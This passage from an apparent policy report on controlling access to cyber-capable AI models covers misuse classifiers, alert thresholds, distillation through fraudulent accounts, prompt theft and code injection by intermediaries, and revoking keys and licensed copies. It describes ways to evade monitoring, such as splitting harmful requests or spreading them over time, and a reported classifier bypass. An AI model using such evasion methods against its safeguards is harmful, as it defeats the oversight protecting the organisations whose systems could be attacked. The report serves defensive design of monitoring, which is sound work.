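2. The server stores the request and the answer, together with the classifier's score, the account, the time and the network address.
3. Other software searches the stored records for patterns across many sessions and accounts. It might find that this user has started asking about the systems of five other companies.
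4. An analyst reads those records, looks up in the register what the hospital has approval to do, and phones the responsible person there.
5. The developer leaves the account alone, lowers its access or suspends it.

Only the classifier is fast enough to stop the first harmful answer. The later steps can catch things the classifier misses, but they can take hours or days, and an agent could finish a break-in by then.

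### How strict to make the classifier

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5. They block cyber requests that are clearly dangerous or ambiguous, and many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Someone who tricks the classifiers slightly will usually get help only with requests in that margin, which aren't dangerous. When the classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

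Researchers at Amazon got past these classifiers in June. They had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, so the bypass probably gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. That figure applies only to this technique, and other techniques may get through more often.

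A wide margin doesn't suit vetted defenders, because much of their daily work falls inside it. The safeguards for users with Red Team Access stopped none of Anthropic's test attacks, so the developer depends almost entirely on the stored records for these users.

An attacker can also split a dangerous job into harmless requests. The thief might ask which version of a program a web server is running, what the latest security update for that program fixed, and how to write a script that sends the server unusual input. A system administrator could have a good reason to ask any of these. If all three concern a company that hasn't hired the hospital to test it, they look like the stages of a break-in. A classifier that checks one request at a time can't detect this pattern, especially if the thief uses a different account for each. Even together, the three requests don't show who has permission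 to test the server.

### When 9 alerts out of 1,009 are real

Suppose ten of the million daily requests are harmful. The classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the 1,009 alerts are correct, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of all requests. If each alert takes half an hour to review, the developer would need 64 analysts.

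It could make the classifier less sensitive. The table shows what might happen, using invented detection rates.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmful requests caught, of 10 | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,009 | 0.9% | 64 |
| 0.01% | 7 | 107 | 6.5% | 7 |
| 0.001% | 4 | 14 | 29% | 1 |

A better option is to keep the sensitive classifier but count its alerts by account. An innocent user who makes 100 requests a day gets a false alert about once every ten days, and very rarely gets several in one day. If a single thief sends all ten harmful requests, that thief's account gets about nine alerts.

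For a user who makes n harmless requests, each with a chance q of a false alert, the chance of at least k false alerts is

1 − Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

With n = 100, q = 0.001 and k = 4, this probability is about 3.6 in a million. An analyst who reviews only accounts with four or more alerts in a day would open about one false case a month among 10,000 users, and would almost always catch the thief.

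A more careful attacker will spread the requests out, so the developer also needs to count alerts by organisation and over longer periods.

| Source of the harmful requests | Rule for opening a case | False cases | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user sends ten in a day | Four alerts for one user in a day | About one a month | Almost certain |
| Ten users at one hospital send one each in a day | Twelve alerts for one organisation in a day | About one a day | About 85% |
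| Ten users at ten organisations send one each every day for a month | Twelve alerts for one user in 30 days | Fewer than one a month | Almost certain, but after about 12 days |

Counting by organisation works less well because a hospital with 50 users already produces about five false alerts a day, which make the nine real ones harder to spot. A developer that deleted its records every night would miss the slow attack in the last row.

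These results are optimistic. They assume that false alerts fall on users at random, but someone who tests passwords for a living may set off the classifier every day. The developer should compare each user with others who do the same kind of work, or analysts will spend their days reviewing honest testers. The calculation also assumes that the classifier has an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful request, but an attacker who finds a way around it may get all ten past.

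Analysts who see mostly false alerts will start dismissing alerts too quickly. The developer can measure this by adding made-up cases of misuse to the queue and counting how many the analysts recognise. It should also test the whole process by having staff imitate a slow attack from a few recipients' accounts, with those recipients' agreement, and timing how long somebody takes to phone. If the analysts miss 5 of 20 such tests, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 49%, so a small number of tests can reveal a bad system but is not enough to show that a system works well.

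### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some misuse involves no dangerous requests. Distillation, for example, means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distill a developer's model to acquire abilities it hasn't developed itself.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges.

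| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted | Main evidence, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, and rewording politically sensitive questions | Accounts with synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image understanding, and agents that use tools and computers | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
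| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data, signs from the infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic reports that the companies used resale services to get around its refusal to sell in China. These services operate large networks of accounts and sell access to Claude and other models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, some through cloud companies, and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

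The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a user in the illustrative example would reach in a week of ordinary work. If the developer limited each account to 200 requests a day, 24,000 accounts could still make 16 million requests in less than four days. With a limit of 20 a day, which would make the model nearly useless to honest customers, it would take about five weeks. Use per account varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged thousands of requests through each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so outsiders can't work out a daily rate.

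The individual prompts looked ordinary too. In a typical one, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic noticed the extraction because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all focused on the same few abilities. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

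Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations because it competes with all three companies and used the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. Its announcement describes the evidence but doesn't include records that outsiders could check. A link to named researchers is stronger evidence than a match with a product plan, but both depend on Anthropic's reading of its own data. Anthropic could also have attributed some exchanges to the wrong customer, because the resale networks mixed traffic from different customers.

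Fast detection matters for a company that releases a new model every few months. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. A developer that searches its records once a month could lose a good deal before noticing.

Vetting makes this kind of extraction much harder, because a resale service can't easily invent 20,000 employees of approved organisations. At the hospital's normal rate of 5,000 requests a day, 13 million exchanges would take about seven years. But DeepSeek's 150,000 would take a month, so one dishonest recipient could carry out a small, well-chosen extraction without exceeding its usual volume. To catch this, the developer would have to notice that a hospital was asking the model to grade reasoning problems instead of examining hospital software. Anthropic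 has also tightened its checks on applicants to security research programmes, which it says were among the routes fraudsters exploited most often, along with educational accounts and start-ups.

A developer can also investigate resale by buying access from a resale service. The developer sends a harmless request containing a unique phrase, then searches its own records for that phrase. The account that sent the request belongs to the reseller or one of its suppliers. A hundred purchases would reveal at most a hundred of 20,000 accounts, but shared payment cards and network addresses could lead to the rest. In a selective programme, a single purchase could identify a recipient that is passing on its access.

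### How long to keep the records

Anthropic requires platforms to keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which gives a developer time to find slow attacks like those in the last row of the alert rules table. The developer can also search old traffic after learning about a new attack. If researchers report a way around the classifiers on the 20th of the month, the developer can check whether anyone used it on the 5th.

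Many customers instead ask for zero data retention, which means that the company running the model doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Prompts for security work reveal a customer's weaknesses. In the illustrative example, 30 days of records from all 200 recipients would contain 30 million requests, and a thief who obtained them could learn how to break into every recipient.

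One such theft happened at Together AI, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. It disclosed that an AI coding agent had exposed one of its passwords on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, a Colombian news report, somebody used the password to download samples of prompts from June and July 2026. The theft was possible because Together AI had kept the prompts.

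A developer can do some of its monitoring without keeping any text. To apply the three rules for opening a case, it needs only the account and time of each classifier alert. It could delete the prompts immediately and keep these records for a year. But an analyst who sees twelve alerts and no prompts can only phone the hospital and ask what the user was doing. Asking the hospital helps against a stolen login but not against a dishonest recipient, and the same is true of Anthropic's plan for customers to hold their own logs. The developer also can't search deleted text for a new trick.

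OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak, so approval for reduced refusals doesn't automatically give a recipient zero data retention. According to OpenAI, a project with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. The guidance for Daybreak customers doesn't explain how Private Safety Processing works, but the name and the requirement suggest that OpenAI is trying to keep some safety checks running for customers whose prompts it doesn't store.

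One way to build such a system would be to run the safety checks in the protected part of a processor. The customer would use an attestation to confirm which program was examining its prompts, and the program would pass on only a score or a warning. The program would also need to store some information between requests, or it would miss slow attacks spread over many requests, as an ordinary classifier does. It could keep an encrypted summary of each user's recent activity, but this is still a form of retention, and a customer that has promised its own clients to store nothing might not accept it.

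Before agreeing to zero retention for its most dangerous tiers, a developer should stage slow attacks against both the private monitoring system and the one it uses for customers whose records it keeps, then compare how many each detects. If the private system detects far fewer, the developer could offer customers who want zero retention a lower tier, where classifiers still block most attacks.

### Intermediaries and planted secrets

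The developer's records may not show who is using the model if the recipient reaches it through an intermediary. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers access to hundreds of models through one service, which passes each request to one of many companies that run the models. A customer's prompt may go through several companies before it reaches the model.

In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), a large test of what happens to prompts sent to providers. Dragos sent two million prompts with hidden tripwires and reported finding three break-ins at providers, theft of prompts and ignored requests for zero retention. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, led the work.

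The tripwires included unique web addresses and real login keys for empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that Moore put each secret into a single request to a single provider. No legitimate system would use the keys, so any use showed the researchers which request had leaked. To find out which reseller was responsible, they sent otherwise identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched for which secrets were used.

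Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the worst case attackers stole a couple of hundred keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's service. According to UA.News, the attackers searched for stored files and passwords and tried to set up lasting access. Some stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that someone was copying the traffic where it entered the provider's systems. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly have those too. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the providers didn't know about the break-ins until Dragos told them.

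Other leaks required no break-in, because some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. TrustList's *OpenRouter drops three AI inference providers after research showed leaked prompts* reports that someone on a home broadband connection opened two of the secret web addresses in the prompts about a day and a half after the prompts had gone through one seller.

Dragos sent prompts containing secret links to the models of a Chinese AI company that it didn't name. The company's systems opened the links from more than half of the prompts, and from about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. This also happened when customers sent their requests to American companies that resold its models. One link turned up in a company chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it to an American provider with a request for zero retention.

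The use of the Amazon keys is the strongest evidence, because a person or program had to take a key out of a prompt and try to log in with it. An opened web address is weaker evidence because, although it shows that some system processed the text, that system could have been an automatic tool that opens every link it finds. The company chat is harder to explain innocently, since the link was still present after more than three weeks and had reached somebody's conversation.

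Dragos sells security services, and TrustList notes that nobody had independently verified the findings when it wrote about them. But actions by several companies support at least part of them. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 of the services it offers, in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no break-in at the company itself.

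Besides the theft at Together AI, two other providers disclosed problems. Phala reported that an attacker had taken over a server that processed requests from OpenRouter. Novita admitted that an incorrect setting had sent some customers' requests to the Chinese company MiniMax from late May until 11 November. ENTER.CO identifies these three as the providers that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December, and neither had Dragos, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

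An intermediary can also change the model's responses. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes another study, which examined 28 paid and 400 free services that forward requests to AI models. Nine of them inserted malicious code into the commands that the model returned, and 17 of the free ones touched Amazon keys that the researchers had planted. An agent runs the commands it receives, so an intermediary that can alter them can take control of the agent's machine. Most of the bad services were free ones from public communities, which an employee in a hurry might use even though a hospital is unlikely to choose them.

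OpenRouter plans to run seeded tests regularly, and an AI developer could do the same with every marketplace, supplier and recipient that handles its customers' prompts. The developer should plant keys to empty accounts, as Dragos did, so that a thief gains nothing from them. If 300 planted secrets produce no alarm, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of prompts on that route lead to someone using the secrets in them. Somebody could still be reading the prompts, because a thief looking for software flaws may store them and never use the keys.

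The simplest protection is to have fewer companies in the chain. Moore recommends running models on the organisation's own hardware where possible, and otherwise dealing directly with a major provider. A developer with a selective programme could require recipients to deal directly with a major provider and to list any other company that can read their prompts.

### What the developer can see without the prompts

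When the developer doesn't handle the requests, it has to rely on other evidence of how people use the model.

| Form of transfer | What the developer can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Requests, answers, accounts and times | What an agent does between requests |
| Cloud marketplace | Whatever the cloud company agrees to share | The prompts, in some arrangements |
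| Hosted access through an intermediary | The intermediary's account and its requests | The people behind the requests |
| Encrypted copy | Attestations, licence renewals and inspection results | Prompts and answers |
| Copy on a disconnected network | What the government chooses to report | Almost everything else |
| Open weights | Public traces, such as altered versions that somebody has posted | Nearly all use |

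If 10 of the 200 recipients in the illustrative example hold encrypted copies, their 500 users make 350,000 requests a week, and the developer sees none of them. With weekly licences, the developer receives ten renewal requests a week, each with an attestation. The attestation shows that the classifiers are still in place, but not what they have blocked.

A developer could learn more from each renewal by building counters into the approved program. The program could report how many requests it had answered that week and how many its classifiers had blocked, without including any of the text. If the hospital's total rose from 35,000 to 350,000, someone might be sharing the copy, or the hospital might be using it heavily to defend itself against an attack. The developer would have to phone the hospital to find out. The recipient should agree to the counters before it receives the copy, because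 even a weekly total can reveal that the recipient is dealing with an emergency.

Inspections can provide some of the remaining information. With the recipient's consent, an inspector can read a sample of the local records, compare the users with the register and check which machines can reach the model. But a recipient that knows the date of the visit can delete records beforehand, unless the approved program keeps a log that the recipient can't alter. If inspections are yearly, misuse that begins at a random time will continue for six months on average before inspectors have a chance to find it.

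Open weights leave even less to examine. Many people who use an open-weight model rent it from a company such as Together AI, which can choose to monitor its customers, but the model's developer usually has no right to see the company's records. When people run the model on their own machines, there may be no records at all.

The developer can still look for public traces. It can ask its secret fingerprint questions on websites that offer similar models, watch for versions with the safeguards removed, and read reports from companies that investigate break-ins. Those investigators often find the attacker's tools without learning which model those tools used. In November, according to Cybernews, the attackers who used Dragos's planted secrets had ARTEX, an AI-driven program for breaking into computers that investigators had linked to several other attacks. A developer can't tell from the tool's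 name alone whether its own model was involved.

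## Withdrawing access and recalling copies

A developer may need to withdraw a model because an analyst has caught a recipient misusing it, a competitor has bought the recipient, or a government has ordered the withdrawal. Users may get months of notice or none. In every case, the developer has to find each key, agent and copy that the recipient holds, and the developer may be unable to reach some of them.

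### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order covered every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national-security grounds.

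Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. One customer, Willison (2026), was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57pm, and the next request failed at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other users may have lost access earlier or later. The error message recommended an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and linked to an explanation.

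Anthropic announced that its other models were unaffected, so the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing should have been able to keep using Mythos Preview.

The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which turned out to be the technique Amazon's researchers had reported. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the administration feared that hostile actors could use such a technique. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

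Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, and later asked for a durable, transparent process that applies equally to all developers. The government had some reason to act before anyone had finished testing, because a bypass that unlocked all the model's abilities could have led to serious damage within days. But the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted more than two weeks, and by then Anthropic had evidence that this bypass gave attackers little or nothing new.

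A shared severity scale might have shortened the argument. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that have an interest in keeping models on sale, so a government may want to set its own thresholds.

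On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic still had to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces, so some customers may have waited longer.

### Recording what a future order might depend on

A developer can withdraw access from some users and not others only if it has already recorded what distinguishes them. Anthropic could tell its customers' accounts apart but could not tell the nationalities of the people using them, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. The 26 June clearance was easier to apply because it named organisations.

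A list of users' nationalities would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may be using a model indirectly. Suppose the hospital in the illustrative example has an agent that scans its network every night under a single key. The key is assigned to the agent, so the list would not show whether a foreign contractor gives the agent its instructions. The hospital would need a record of who can instruct each agent and who can see its results.

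The register should at least let the developer select users by employer, country of work, access tier, model and marketplace, and organisations by country and owner. Nationality is more sensitive, so a hospital could keep it in its own staff records and mark each user in the developer's system only as "eligible" or "not eligible" under a given restriction. The developer would then depend on the hospital's records, and a government might not accept that.

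No developer can predict every user attribute that an order will mention. If its records lack one, the developer can suspend everyone's access, send each of the 200 responsible people a list of their users, and restore each organisation's access once its responsible person has marked who may return. If 150 of the responsible people answer within a day, up to 7,500 of the 10,000 users could be back on the second day. This is practical for a selective programme, but would have been much harder for Fable 5, which anyone could buy.

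### Withdrawing with notice

OpenAI took much longer over Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose between AI models. SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November. OpenAI wasn't confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, it had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

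OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed. During that time, Cursor would keep access to existing models but get no new ones. OpenAI could use this right to cancel only for a limited time after the change of ownership. A developer with a similar clause should require recipients to report a sale immediately, or it may learn of the sale too late to act.

Cursor's users could connect their own OpenAI keys or switch to another company's model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that the keys would not work with autocomplete, background agents or automations. Cursor's co-founder put OpenAI's share of the tool's model traffic at only about 5%.

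OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's French news report *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the renamed tool keeps OpenAI's models and also gets the more advanced Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* mentions stronger protections on how the models and their outputs can be used. The companies have given few details, so outsiders can't judge whether these protections address OpenAI's original concern.

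The notice period kept programmers from losing access suddenly and gave the two companies time to negotiate. It also left SpaceX with OpenAI's existing models for another three months. If SpaceX had wanted to train its own models on OpenAI's answers, as Musk had admitted xAI did, it would have had plenty of time. Withholding new models limited what SpaceX could gain.

Planned retirements allow even more notice. OpenAI announced on 11 June that it would end API access to GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers have fine-tuned stop on the same day.

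| Withdrawal | Notice to users | Alternatives for users |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the government's order | None | Claude Opus 4.8, an older model |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, after a change of owner | 76 days, then an extension and a reversal | Their own OpenAI keys for some features, or another company's model |
| GPT-5 and o3, at the end of their planned life | Six months | A newer OpenAI model |

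The right notice period depends on the worst thing the recipient could do before it ends. Someone using a stolen login should get none. A hospital with a new owner could get a month or two, if the developer lowers the hospital's access tier and monitors its use closely in the meantime. The contract has to state these periods, because the law may not. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those the provider drops.

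### Disabling keys and stopping agents

With hosted access, the developer can end a recipient's use from its own servers. The order of the steps matters:

1. The developer looks up all the recipient's users, keys, projects, marketplace accounts and running agents in the register.
2. It blocks the account from creating new keys. Otherwise the software that replaces keys every week, or a thief with an administrator's login, will simply make more.
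3. It disables the existing keys and ends every open login session. An hour-long pass issued just beforehand may still work until it expires, unless the servers also check a list of blocked passes.
4. It asks each marketplace that serves the recipient to do the same, and gets a time for when this happened.
5. It sends a harmless request by each route, using a test account in the same group. Every request should fail.

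Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check whether a managed service or secondary platform could still be sending requests to a suspended model. The developer can check for this too by searching its logs for any request that succeeded after the suspension.

Disabling the keys doesn't completely stop an agent that runs on the operator's machines. The agent can no longer get new commands from the model, but a program it has already started, such as a scan of several thousand addresses, will keep running. The operator may have set the agent to switch to another company's model if the first one fails. The developer therefore has to phone the person on duty, who can end the programs, cancel any scheduled tasks and disable the agent's credentials.

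A sudden stop can also do damage. If the agent is moving the hospital's patient records to a repaired database, stopping it halfway could leave both databases unusable. Unless the agent is harming someone, the developer could refuse new tasks but let the current task run for another 15 minutes, so that a person can bring the system to a safe state.

### Letting a licence lapse

The developer can disable an encrypted copy only indirectly, by refusing to renew its licence. The copy requests a new licence at regular intervals, and the developer sends one only if the recipient is still approved and the machine's attestation is valid. Without a current licence, the approved program stops answering and erases the decrypted weights from memory.

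If licences last 24 hours and copies renew them every 24 hours, a copy can keep running for up to 24 hours after the developer revokes it. The average is 12 hours, because the revocation is equally likely to come at any point in the licence's life. If the developer revokes all ten copies in the illustrative example at once, and they renew at unrelated times, the last one stops after about 22 hours on average.

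If the hospital's internet connection fails just before a renewal, its copy stops, perhaps in the middle of an attack. To reduce this risk, the copy can renew its licence early. If a licence lasts L hours and the copy renews it every r hours, the licence always has between L − r and L hours left, and L − r/2 on average. The copy will therefore keep running through any connection failure shorter than L − r hours.

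| Licence lasts | Copy renews it every | Average time to stop after revocation | Longest time to stop | Interruption the copy always survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | None |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 21 hours | 24 hours | Up to 18 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3½ days | 7 days | None |

For a hospital, a 24-hour licence renewed every six hours seems a reasonable compromise. The average time to stop rises from 12 hours to 21, but the maximum stays the same and an overnight network failure doesn't shut the copy down. The program can also check the developer's server for a stop order every few minutes, which makes revocation much faster as long as the recipient leaves the connection open. A dishonest recipient will cut the connection, and the copy will then run until its licence expires.

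The program needs a clock that the machine's owner can't turn back, or one licence would last forever. It must also reject old licences that somebody has saved and replayed. These measures don't help if the recipient has extracted the weights by attacking the processor, because the recipient can then run them in a program that doesn't check for a licence.

### When the developer can only ask for deletion

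A recipient with an unencrypted copy, such as a government with a disconnected network, has to delete the copy itself. The developer should ask for a signed list of the machines and backups that held the weights or further-trained versions of them, with the date each was wiped. An inspector can check the listed machines, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists, since a complete copy fits on a few easily hidden disks.

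Encryption makes the developer less dependent on the hospital to delete every copy. If the developer stops releasing the key to an encrypted copy, the hospital can no longer use that copy or its backups, including any it has forgotten. The developer should still ask for deletion, in case someone later obtains the key.

The contract should also cover returning or destroying what the recipient produced with the model, since a list of unpatched flaws in a power company's software is still dangerous after the recipient loses access to the model. But the developer shouldn't ask defenders to destroy findings they still need for repairs.

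The developer can't recall open weights. It can only remove the files from its own page, ask websites to take down copies, and ask hosting companies to stop running the model. These steps make the model harder for a casual user to find.

### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. It may also request less drastic measures, such as steps to comply with the Act, or steps to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

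The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments there to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same meanings presumably apply to models. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall aims to get the system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. With hosted access, the developer could do both by disabling the keys of European recipients, provided the register shows which recipients are in the EU. With open weights, the developer could comply with a withdrawal by taking down its files, but it could not carry out a full recall.

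This procedure is closer than the American directive to the transparent process Anthropic asked for. It may be too slow to stop a bypass that criminals are already using, in which case the developer would have to act on its own.

### Limiting the harm to defenders

A hospital that loses access to the model may be left with half-finished repairs, a list of flaws it can no longer check and an automated service that has stopped working. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the businesses and governments in allied countries that lost access in June had no contractual remedy. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access in advance.

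They also think the danger of relying on foreign models is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. A hospital without Fable 5 can still install patches and change default passwords. The June suspension is also a mild example, because customers had had only three days to build the model into their work. The same order after a year of use could stop far more services.

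A fallback model reduces the harm, but it may do the job badly. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a development project that was making solid progress with Fable 5 but stopped when the model disappeared, because the older Opus models were much less accurate at the task. Before it needs a fallback, a recipient should test it on real work and settle any questions about confidential data and promises to clients, since Greenberg Traurig warns that these may need review before a company switches models.

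Some fallbacks fail along with the original model. Another model from the same developer won't help if the developer ends the whole relationship, and one government could restrict several companies at once. For a critical service, it makes sense to have a second hosted model for ordinary interruptions and a downloaded open-weight model for more serious ones.

The switch to another model can be automatic or manual. When OpenAI retires a model, requests to it fail until the customer changes the model setting. Google instead redirects requests for some of its retired models to a newer one, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), so the customer's program keeps working but the answers, speed and cost may change. An automatic switch suits a hospital that needs continuous service, but a weaker model might miss a flaw, and staff would then believe there was none. The system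 should therefore label each answer with the model that produced it, and staff should repeat important checks when the better model returns.

The developer can also withdraw only part of a recipient's access. In the monitoring example, the alert rule for individual users opens about one false case a month. Each time, suspending the whole organisation would interrupt the work of 50 innocent people, rather than just the one suspected user. Moving a recipient the developer has doubts about to a lower tier is less disruptive still, because routine defensive work can continue. The developer should disable keys in a way it can undo within minutes, since some suspensions will be mistakes.

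### A withdrawal drill

A developer can find out how well all this works only by practising. The June directive came late on a Friday, so at least one drill should start outside office hours. The developer could run it as follows:

1. A manager gives the staff on duty an unexpected order, such as "withdraw GPT-type access from everyone employed by this subcontractor". The order should depend on something other than a company name, to test the register.
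2. The staff disable a special test key for each of the 200 recipients. This tests every route without interrupting anyone's work.
3. They withdraw real access from a few recipients that have agreed to take part. Each one switches to its fallback.
4. A separate team sends a request by every route once a minute, as Willison's script did, and records the last one that succeeds.
5. Every recipient's responsible person confirms that they received the order. Those taking part also confirm that their agents and copies have stopped, and report which services failed.
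6. The staff restore everything and time that too.

The table sets out the main measures and applies them to the June suspension.

| Measure | How to calculate it | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke | From the order to the last successful request on any route | At least 4 hours 37 minutes, from one user's log |
| Share confirmed | Recipients whose access has demonstrably ended, divided by all those the order covers | Unknown |
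| People cut off unnecessarily | Users who lost access although the order didn't cover them | Every American user |
| Services broken | Services that stopped or gave worse results on the fallback | At least one development project |
| Time to restore | From permission to resume until the last route works again | About a day on Anthropic's own services; longer on marketplaces |

Suppose the developer carries out a real withdrawal from all 200 recipients and can't confirm it for three of them. Coverage is 197 out of 200, or 98.5%. The three are probably among the ten recipients with encrypted copies, because the developer can check the 190 with hosted access in its own server logs. If so, it has confirmed withdrawal for only 70% of the copies. If each of the three has 50 users working at the usual rate, they could make up to 15,000 more requests in total before their 24-hour licences run out.

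The developer should therefore report the share confirmed separately for hosted accounts, agents and copies. It should phone the three recipients the same day and send an inspector to any that doesn't answer. The licences lapse within 24 hours, and any copy still running after that is no longer under the developer's control.
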